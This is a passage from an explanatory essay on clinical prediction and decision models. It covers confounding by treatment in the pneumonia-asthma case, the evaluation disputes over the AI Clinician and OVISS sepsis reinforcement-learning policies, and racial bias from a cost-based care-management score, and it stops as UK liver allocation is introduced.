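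Some tools for patients already record their preferences. Suwanvecho and colleagues mention iCanDecide, which does this for women with breast cancer and lets their clinicians see the answers. In *Toward a Value-Based Therapy Recommendation Model*, Liu and Xiao (2023) propose software that would combine clinical evidence with published findings on how patients' values affect treatment decisions, and use those findings as arguments for or against each therapy. This could help a doctor see which values matter for a given choice, though the patient would still have to say which of them she holds.

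The best design would probably show the medical estimates first, unranked, then ask about the patient's preferences, and then offer a ranking that the patient can adjust. But if A gave both more months and milder side effects, almost everyone would choose it, and a long conversation about q would waste the patient's time. The program could ask the questions only when the ranking changes within the range of values that real patients hold, and mark those choices as close.

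### Values in language-model advice

Watson displayed its ranking and an outcome statistic, but a large language model that answers a treatment question in prose may give no criterion. The weight its answer gives to longer life, comfort and cost can come from the training text, the developer's later adjustments or the wording of the question. Kohane and colleagues' Human Values Project addresses the values built into such advice.

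The example with A and B suggests how to look for them. A tester gives the model the same medical facts many times and changes only what the prompt says about the patient's wishes. In some runs she wants as much time as possible, in others she dreads being bedridden, and in the rest the prompt doesn't mention her wishes. Value-flexible advice should favor A when she wants time and B when she dreads being bedridden. The runs without a stated wish show the model's default. If it usually recommends A in those runs, it ranks treatments by survival, much as Watson did. If it responds first with a question about what she wants, she can choose the standard herself.

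## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Almost everyone agrees that a pneumonia patient should survive, whereas patients can disagree about what a cancer treatment should achieve. Even with an agreed goal, a model can predict survival accurately and still give advice that would lead to deaths. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project led from the University of Pittsburgh, in which several models rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients.

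### The task and the data

Pneumonia caused over 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, which cost more than $3 billion. The Pittsburgh researchers wanted to identify as many patients as possible who could safely stay at home, where treatment is cheaper and usually more comfortable. In a lecture, Caruana (2017) summarized home treatment as antibiotics and a request to call if the patient did not feel better.

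*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. Each record held 46 facts, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma, and showed whether the patient died in the hospital. About 11% of the patients did. The team fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

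The decision was between home and hospital, but every patient in the data had been treated in a hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged this in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). Their program searched the records for if-then rules and kept a set that made few costly errors. When they counted a death among "low risk" patients as 30 times worse than a survivor labeled "high risk", the rules labeled 1,521 test patients low risk, and 15 of them died. That met the 1% death rate that the project's clinicians considered appropriate. But the result is evidence about home care only if these patients would have done as well without the hospital, an assumption that Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check on data that included outpatients.

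### How intensive care made asthma look protective

One rule the program found was that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

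The pattern is well established. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and found that patients with asthma had 20% lower odds of death after adjustment for the other recorded factors, whichever kind of model they used. The explanation based on intensive care has less support, because Caruana and colleagues give no figures on who received it. People with asthma may also seek help sooner, or doctors may admit them with milder pneumonia. None of these explanations would make asthma a reason to send someone home.

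An example with invented numbers, more extreme than the real ones, shows how the error arises. Suppose 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care but only 5% would die in intensive care, and hospitals send all of them to intensive care. Pneumonia patients without asthma receive ordinary care, and 10% of them die.

| | 100 patients with asthma | 900 patients without |
|---|---|---|
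| Care in the records | Intensive | Ordinary |
| Deaths in the records | 5 | 90 |
| Deaths if everyone received ordinary care | 15 | 90 |

A logistic regression with asthma as its only input (1 for a patient with asthma, 0 for anyone else) fits these records best with a constant a = −2.20 and an asthma weight b = −0.75. Because b is negative, asthma lowers the predicted risk. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, all 100 patients with asthma go home and lose the care that kept their death rate at 5%. Even if home care is as good as ordinary hospital care, 15 of them die instead of 5.

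This is confounding by treatment, the same distortion that made blood-pressure tablets look harmful in the PREDICT model. For the decision about home care, b should be +0.46, which gives a risk of 15%. But nobody can calculate that value from these records, because no patient with asthma received ordinary care. Doctors in real hospitals presumably made some exceptions, but for reasons such as an unusually mild case. Programs that learn whole treatment policies from records, such as the AI Clinician for sepsis, face the same difficulty.

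### Why tests on past records miss the error

Held-out patients received the same care as the training cases. In the example, the model predicts that 5% of held-out patients with asthma will die, and 5% do, so it is perfectly calibrated for them. External validation at another hospital would give the same result if that hospital also sent patients with asthma to intensive care.

A developer who chose between models by their accuracy on past cases would even keep the dangerous model, which sends patients with asthma home, over a corrected one. On the invented records, the original model has an AUROC of 0.53, which is low because asthma is its only input. A corrected model that ranks patients with asthma as higher risk than the others scores 0.47.

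Once the hospital acted on the model, ten more people would die before the error became visible. The death rate among patients with asthma would then be three times the predicted rate, and the AUROC would have fallen to 0.48.

### Why the team rejected the neural network

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that the networks reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one pneumonia dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients described above, the advantage was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues found even smaller differences between the methods among the patients each model rated safest. Whether the models labeled 10% or 60% of patients as survivors, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

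The researchers assumed that if the asthma pattern was in the rules, it was in the neural networks too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs or refitting the networks without those patients. But they worried that a network might contain similar errors that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could then rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending these women home. Nobody could find such a pattern by reading the network's weights.

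They therefore chose logistic regression. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive number. This choice was sensible on the evidence they had. The networks' AUROC was 0.02 higher, but it was measured on hospital patients, so the difference mattered little for a decision about care at home. Part of the networks' accuracy could also have come from the same patterns that made them dangerous.

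### An additive model that people can read and edit

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a method meant to avoid the choice between accuracy and readability. Their generalized additive model has the form

log odds of death = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

where the odds are the chance of death divided by the chance of survival. In logistic regression each f has to be a straight line, but here it can take any shape that fits the data. The designers can draw each single-input term as a graph and each pair as a heat map. To get a patient's risk, the program reads one value from each graph or map, adds them up and converts the total to a probability. One extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

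The pneumonia model had 56 terms, including 10 for pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 AAAS conference abstract, reports that the model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project.

The asthma graph showed lower risk for patients with asthma than for those without. An expert can delete such a graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But deleting it may leave the predicted risk too low. In the invented example, setting b to zero gives a patient with asthma a risk of 10%, when the true risk is 15%. Redrawing the graph requires a figure from outside the records, and experts cannot use the held-out cases to confirm it because it describes care that those patients did not receive. If the model is refitted without asthma, the graphs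 for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also inputs, could absorb part of the same pattern.

The graphs also showed two similar problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. Lengerich and colleagues later estimated the reductions in the odds of death at 18% for chronic lung disease and more than 30% for chest pain. The 1990s team also had readable models but had not recognized either problem, so a readable model helps only if someone with the right knowledge examines each part of it.

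### What inspection cannot catch

Inspection works best when confounding reverses the expected direction of an effect. Suppose intensive care had reduced the death rate among patients with asthma to only 11%. The graph would show that asthma slightly increased risk, and a doctor would probably accept it, but the model would still understate the risk for patients with asthma treated at home by four percentage points.

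Other patterns are hard to interpret even when visible. In the pneumonia model, risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the later jump could also be due to chance. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right, and an expert who smooths out every surprising pattern may remove a real effect. The same paper also describes a hospital readmission model with over 4,000 terms, far too many for anyone to examine carefully.

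Lengerich and colleagues automated part of the search with a program that looks for sudden jumps in risk and for risks that peak and then fall as a patient's test result gets worse. In recent intensive-care records, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and lower at severe levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply as creatinine increased, which suggests that treatment was protecting the sickest patients. The problem is therefore not limited to the 1980s records. However, the program misses treatments that lower risk smoothly, because they produce neither a jump nor a peak.

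All of this concerns experts who check a model before anyone uses it. Whether explanations help a doctor judge a single piece of advice is a separate question.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

If a hospital acted on the asthma prediction, it would at least see the prediction fail. But a prediction of a bad outcome can come true because doctors respond to it by withholding treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it treats only those predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumors respond better to radiation.

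Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the hospital gave everyone radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow group, but without it only 20 of the fast group survive. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model was working better.

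Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, and the hospital used to give a single treatment either to everyone or to no one. It now treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, so one group is treated and the other is not. The mix of patients stays the same. If the outcome is good, such as survival, and the treatment does not make it less likely in either group, AUROC cannot fall. If the hospital previously treated everyone and the treatment helps the group that loses it, the policy also causes harm. The result holds however accurate the model was on past records.

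A fall in AUROC can also follow either a helpful or a harmful change in treatment. If a hospital starts giving an effective drug to high-risk patients whom it previously left untreated, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's and AUROC falls. AUROC also falls if the hospital used to treat everyone and stops treating low-risk patients who were benefiting. The asthma case resembles the second change, but the proof doesn't cover it because hospitals already treated patients with asthma differently.

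Checking calibration would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has had no effect on outcomes, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. A useful model should therefore become miscalibrated too. The direction of the error suggests whether patients gained or lost, but changes in other treatments or in the patient population can produce the same shift.

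These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is. In some simulations, AUROC rose by more than 0.1 under a harmful policy, even though the treatment effects were not extreme. In practice, doctors weigh many facts at once and rarely treat everyone alike. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such decisions to future work.

The mechanism can also prevent doctors from discovering a mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies machine support for the lungs to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, such as some stem-cell transplant recipients. If the technology improves enough to save them, doctors at that hospital will not find out, because none of these patients receive it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests that developers updating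 a model give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would reduce the distortion but leave fewer cases to learn from, and the hospital would have to record which decisions the model had affected.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a randomized trial the best test of such a model, and Cooper and colleagues also preferred to run one before anyone relied on the pneumonia predictions. A trial could expose errors that inspection misses, but testing the unedited pneumonia model this way would be unethical because the researchers already knew that its advice could deprive patients of intensive care. They would have to correct the errors they could find before enrolling anyone.

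## The AI Clinician: learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

The pneumonia models made one estimate per patient, but treating sepsis in intensive care requires a series of decisions, because doctors adjust doses for days as the patient's condition changes. Sepsis can lower blood pressure until the organs receive too little blood. Doctors respond with intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Excess fluid can build up in the tissues and damage organs, and experts disagree about the right balance between fluid and vasopressors.

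Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Unlike a sepsis alert, which only warns that a patient may have sepsis, the program recommends a dose of fluid and of vasopressor every four hours. The researchers reported that its policy, the rule it uses to choose doses for a patient's condition, had a higher estimated value than the policy of the doctors who had treated the patients. Nobody had treated a patient by the program's policy, so the claim depended on how they estimated its value.

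### From records to recommended doses

The program learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, held in a public database called MIMIC-III. The team divided each record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and extracted 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. They left out patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, because the doctors were no longer choosing doses to help those patients survive.

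The k-means algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups, called "states", based on how similar their measurements were. The program treats all patients in a state as interchangeable. For each treatment, the team defined five dose levels, one for no dose and four for ranges that each held a quarter of the doses doctors had given.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg of body weight per minute) |
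|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The two treatments together give 25 possible actions. For each state and action, the team counted how often patients moved to each other state, died or left intensive care, and turned the counts into probabilities. They ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They assigned +100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with no points for anything in between.

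Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding the actions that bring the highest total reward over a whole sequence of decisions. The value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × V(s′)]

The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. T is the probability of moving to s′, R is the reward on arrival, and V is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

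Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient could receive either fluid alone or fluid with a vasopressor. With fluid alone, she has a 50% chance of recovering within four hours, a 10% chance of dying and a 40% chance of moving to a state worth 20 points. The value of this treatment is 0.5 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.99 × 20 = 47.9. With the vasopressor, she has a 40% chance of recovering, a 5% chance of dying and a 55% chance of moving to a state worth 40 points, which gives 56.8. The program would choose the vasopressor even though it makes recovery within four hours less likely, because it leaves her in a better state if she has neither recovered nor died by then.

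The values of later states depend on the doses chosen there, so the program can't calculate everything in one pass. It starts with a random policy, works out the value of each state, switches each state to its best action and repeats until the policy stops changing. These calculations use the recorded probabilities T, which also reflect why doctors chose their doses, so the policy is vulnerable to confounding by treatment, the distortion that made asthma look protective.

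### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation uses the records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how well a new policy would have done. The usual method gives more weight to patients who received the doses the new policy would have chosen.

Take an invented patient who received three doses in a row. The system would have chosen each of them with probability 0.9, while doctors chose each with probability 0.3 for patients in the same state. The whole sequence would therefore occur with probability 0.729 under the system and 0.027 under the doctors. It would be 27 times as common if the system were in charge, so this patient counts 27 times. In general,

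w = product over all steps of (system's probability of the recorded dose / doctors' probability of it)

and the estimated value of the policy is Σ(w × reward) / Σw.

Now put this patient in a group with nine others who each count once. The weights sum to 36, and she holds 75% of the total. If all ten survive, the policy scores +100. If she alone dies, it scores (900 − 2,700) / 36 = −50. Statisticians describe this concentration by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 36² / (27² + 9), or about 1.8. The ten patients carry roughly as much information about the new policy as two patients would if they counted equally.

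Longer stays make the problem worse. If doctors had an even chance of agreeing with the system at each step, only one patient in 8,192 would match it for 13 steps in a row. When a system always picks a single dose, one disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. Komorowski and colleagues avoided zeros by scoring a softened policy that follows the system's choice 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining actions. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but a matching dose still counts about 2,400 times as much as a mismatch if the 1% is shared equally among 24 actions and doctors were equally likely to choose either dose.

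### The published result

The team built 500 versions of the model from different groupings of the data and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of its value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States, from a database run by the equipment maker Philips. The paper disclosed that one author worked for Philips and another received funding from it. On the scale from −100 to +100, the AI policy had a median estimated value of 84.5 and the doctors' policy 56.9.

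The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the Philips data received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the program's policy. In a separate analysis, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as doses got further above or below them.

### How much the score could show

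*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar model on MIMIC-III several months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both papers, so the warning came partly from the AI Clinician team itself. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had any weight under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The published AI Clinician was a different model with a softened policy, so the figure of 25 does not carry over directly, but its evaluation weights patients in the same way.

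Gottesman and colleagues also give a rough formula for translating a score into a death rate m: value ≈ γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m), where γ is the discount factor and T is the number of steps. With γ at 0.99 and about 14 steps, the doctors' score of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the 16.4% of Philips patients who died in the hospital. The AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. If the patients with most of the weight in the estimate had short stays, the implied rate would be higher, but even with no discount it would be under 8%. The score therefore implies that better doses of two familiar treatments would prevent at least half of the deaths. According to the 2018 paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed. An error in the estimate seems much more likely than an effect of that size.

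Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to another oddity in the AI Clinician team's published results. A "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluid or vasopressors, scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Gottesman and colleagues had also noticed this, and explained that the only patients who match such a policy are those who received neither treatment, who were mostly less ill to begin with.

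Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this explanation held for the zero-drug score but not for their own policy, which gives more vasopressor than doctors do. Their reply answers the charge that the program scored well by recommending nothing, but it doesn't show that patients whose treatment matched the program's recommendations were as ill as the rest. The comparison is sound only if they were, or if the recorded variables capture every relevant difference. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), a paper on how clinicians can review such policies, notes that studies have justified learned sepsis policies with the same methods that rate a zero-drug policy highly.

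The finding that mortality was lowest when doses matched the recommendations is weaker still. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment, and got a similar U shape each time. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises as doses move further from almost any policy that usually recommends small ones. The 2019 reply also acknowledged a flaw in the original graph. Because of how it averaged doses, a patient who received a liter too much fluid and later a liter too little counted as having followed the recommendations.

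### What the states left out

Correcting for confounding requires data on whatever guided the doctors' choices, but a database may lack some of it, such as how a patient looked. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher, even though doctors had almost never tried it.

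The AI Clinician's designers guarded against this by limiting it to actions that doctors took fairly often. According to their 2019 reply, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. The restriction is sensible, but in the other 237 states at most 5% of patients had received the recommended action, and doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for treating those few differently.

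Grouping patients into states loses further information, and the learned policy can depend on where the algorithm draws the boundaries. Gottesman and colleagues ran k-means with 100 groups, learned a policy, and then repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Two programs that picked at random from 25 actions would agree 4% of the time. The 2018 team built 500 versions but used them to select the highest-scoring policy, which doesn't show whether the versions agreed on how to treat a particular patient.

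Jeter and colleagues complained that the paper gave no evidence that the table of transitions fitted the data. The team responded by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. The match is close, but it tests the table only for the doses that patients received.

The four-hour steps cause a different kind of error. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so within one step a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a nurse can start the drug and the pressure can recover. The averaged record may then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and Jeter and colleagues warned that the program could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to follow rapid changes.

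### Doses that looked wrong

To see what such a program would recommend, Jeter and colleagues built their own version. For one patient, it advised no treatment for several hours when blood pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mm Hg. This alarming advice is poor evidence about the AI Clinician, whose code had not yet been released when they did this work. Their version used different code, one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. The patient was also unusual, as noted in the reply, because the real doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little increase in the drug.

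Jeter and colleagues thought the program made such mistakes because its only reward was survival, and they wanted to reward restoring blood pressure as well. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments can improve a short-term measurement while worsening long-term survival, and that trials comparing different blood-pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality. Survival does seem the better goal, but a single reward at the end of a long stay gives the algorithm very little information about which of a dozen doses mattered. Rewarding blood pressure would give it a clearer signal, but of something less important to patients.

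The two groups also disagreed about giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, which Jeter and colleagues considered harmful by definition. The reply described the recommendation as a different strategy that uses less fluid and gives low doses of vasopressor to more patients. It cited a 2019 randomized trial in which early norepinephrine (the usual first vasopressor) brought shock under control more often. That trial supports earlier use in patients with septic shock, the severe form of sepsis with persistently low blood pressure, but not the particular doses the AI Clinician would choose or the use of vasopressors in patients without shock. There was little dispute about readiness, since the reply says the system was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and might have learned some incorrect decisions.

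### OVISS: a narrower question

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients with septic shock who already receive norepinephrine. The study, known as OVISS, changed several features that critics of the AI Clinician had criticized. It used one-hour steps and chose only whether to start the drug at each step. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ function and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

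The team fitted the model to 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients at those other hospitals, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Off-policy evaluation scored the model's recommendations 31 points above the doctors' decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. Among the 628 California patients held back for testing, the interval ran from −48 to 129, which includes both large harm and large benefit.

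The headline result came from a different method, which compared hours when doctors acted as the model advised with hours when they didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between the patients. When doctors' actions agreed with the model, the odds of death in the hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, in CHEST Physician, presents this as an effect of starting the drug earlier, but quotes critical care physician Natalie Achamallah's caution that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes the decision better than clinicians do.

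Her caution is justified, because the result depended on analysis choices. When the team lowered the discount γ from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included 1, the value for no association. The result also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight. None of these alternatives is obviously worse than the original choice.

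Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded difference between patients could explain the whole association if it were linked to both agreement with the model and mortality by a ratio of about 1.46. Links that strong are not unusual in intensive care. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, and the authors suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of more watchful care. But they also ran two checks designed to expose false associations, and neither found one. One tested whether agreement with the model predicted deaths in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, which it should not.

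Evidence from other studies is mixed. The Bottom Line's appraisal, *OVISS*, notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis did not show a significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not settle the best time to start vasopressin, so OVISS could still be right. In *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, the critical care society SCCM concludes from another 2025 study of large databases that the severity of shock affects outcomes more than any fixed time limit for starting the drug.

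### Tests with doctors and patients

No randomized trial appears to have shown that a learned policy for treating sepsis improves patients' outcomes. OVISS was itself a study of past records, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use would require randomized trials. *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, published by HospiMedica, reports that they plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. They also cite REINFORCE, a trial that used reinforcement learning to personalize messages about taking medication, where a bad choice is far less dangerous than it is in dosing.

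Researchers have also tested how doctors respond to the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because the program and the original doctors had agreed on only one of the two treatments. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians chose from a grid of treatments that experts had scored for quality. Such experiments can measure whether advice moves prescriptions toward what experts prefer. But if matching expert preference were a sufficient standard, there would be little reason to learn a policy from patient outcomes.

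OVISS would be easier to test than the AI Clinician because it concerns one drug and one decision. A trial could compare hospitals with and without its advice. But the model recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, so a good result might mean only that most people with septic shock should receive the drug early, which a one-line guideline could achieve. In the OVISS records, starting everyone on vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock was not associated with lower mortality, which suggests that individual timing may matter. Because those records have the gaps described earlier, a trial would still need a third group of hospitals that gives vasopressin early to everyone.

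## A US care-management score and the UK liver score: how the choice of target sets the ranking

The designers of the AI Clinician rewarded one outcome, survival to 90 days, and the program's doses followed from that choice. Designers make a similar choice when software ranks patients for something scarce. Watson for Oncology ranked treatments for one person, so its standard could conflict with what that patient wanted. When patients compete for a place in a care program or for an organ, the standard also determines who goes without. US health systems have used a ranking of this kind to choose patients for extra nursing care, and the UK has used another since 2018 to offer livers to transplant patients.

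### A score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use risk-scoring software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply commercial risk scores of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

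Ideally a hospital would enroll the patients whom the program would help most, but ordinary records are a poor guide to treatment effects. Health systems therefore assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, and developers use next year's medical bills as a measure of sickness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested whether bills are a good measure of sickness in one of the most widely used scores.

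The researchers had access to the score's inputs, its target and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. Their data covered insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 were white. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% of scores for care management, and asked primary-care doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

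The score was fair to both groups when judged by its own target, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked calibration separately by race would have found little to correct.

### Why equal cost did not mean equal illness

When the researchers compared health instead of cost, they found that Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is crude, since it gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. But laboratory results and other measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, anemia and kidney failure, and higher blood pressure.

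This happens because medical bills reflect the care patients receive rather than how sick they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Suppose two women have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and has a planned operation, and her bills come to $12,000. The other goes without some of that care because she cannot easily leave work or reach the clinic, and her bills come to $10,200. A model that predicted both bills to the dollar would still rank the first woman higher.

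Black patients had lower costs than white patients for inpatient surgery and specialist visits but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they received care late. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport and childcare explain part of the difference. They also cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor, so trust or communication may also play a part.

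The care-management score would have gone wrong even if its predictions had been perfect, because its target was spending. The pneumonia model had a sensible target, death, but was trained on records in which intensive care had already changed who died.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to express the gap in numbers of patients. They repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

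That second figure measures the size of the gap better than it predicts the effect of a fair score. The swaps used the conditions patients turned out to have, which could not be known in advance. They also moved only Black patients in and white patients out, although some white patients below the cut-off must have been sicker than others above it.

### What changing the target achieved

For a more practical test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows what each model captured in its top 3% of patients.

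| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model on chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest, and the patients it ranked highest still had almost as much avoidable cost. Care-management programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so even a hospital concerned only with its budget had reason to prefer avoidable cost to total cost as the target.

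Doctors had a chance to correct the original ranking, because the hospital referred so many patients to them, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level had been selected. A doctor who sees one patient at a time, with a score attached, cannot easily notice that the score tends to be too low for a whole group.

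After the team contacted it, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The team and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that reduction was automatic, because the new target included the quantity used to measure the bias. Still, the change required neither a new kind of algorithm nor information about race.

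The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the count probably understates illness among the same patients the cost score missed. It also doesn't show who would benefit most from a nurse's attention. The program may be unable to help some very sick people, but it might keep others with two badly managed conditions out of the hospital.

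### Two survival estimates and a subtraction

The UK liver score's target sounds much closer to the goal. NHS Blood and Transplant, the UK's organ donation service, introduced a new system in March 2018 to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Until then, the service had offered livers to transplant centers by region, and the centers had chosen patients by estimated need. The new scheme offers livers to named patients across the country.

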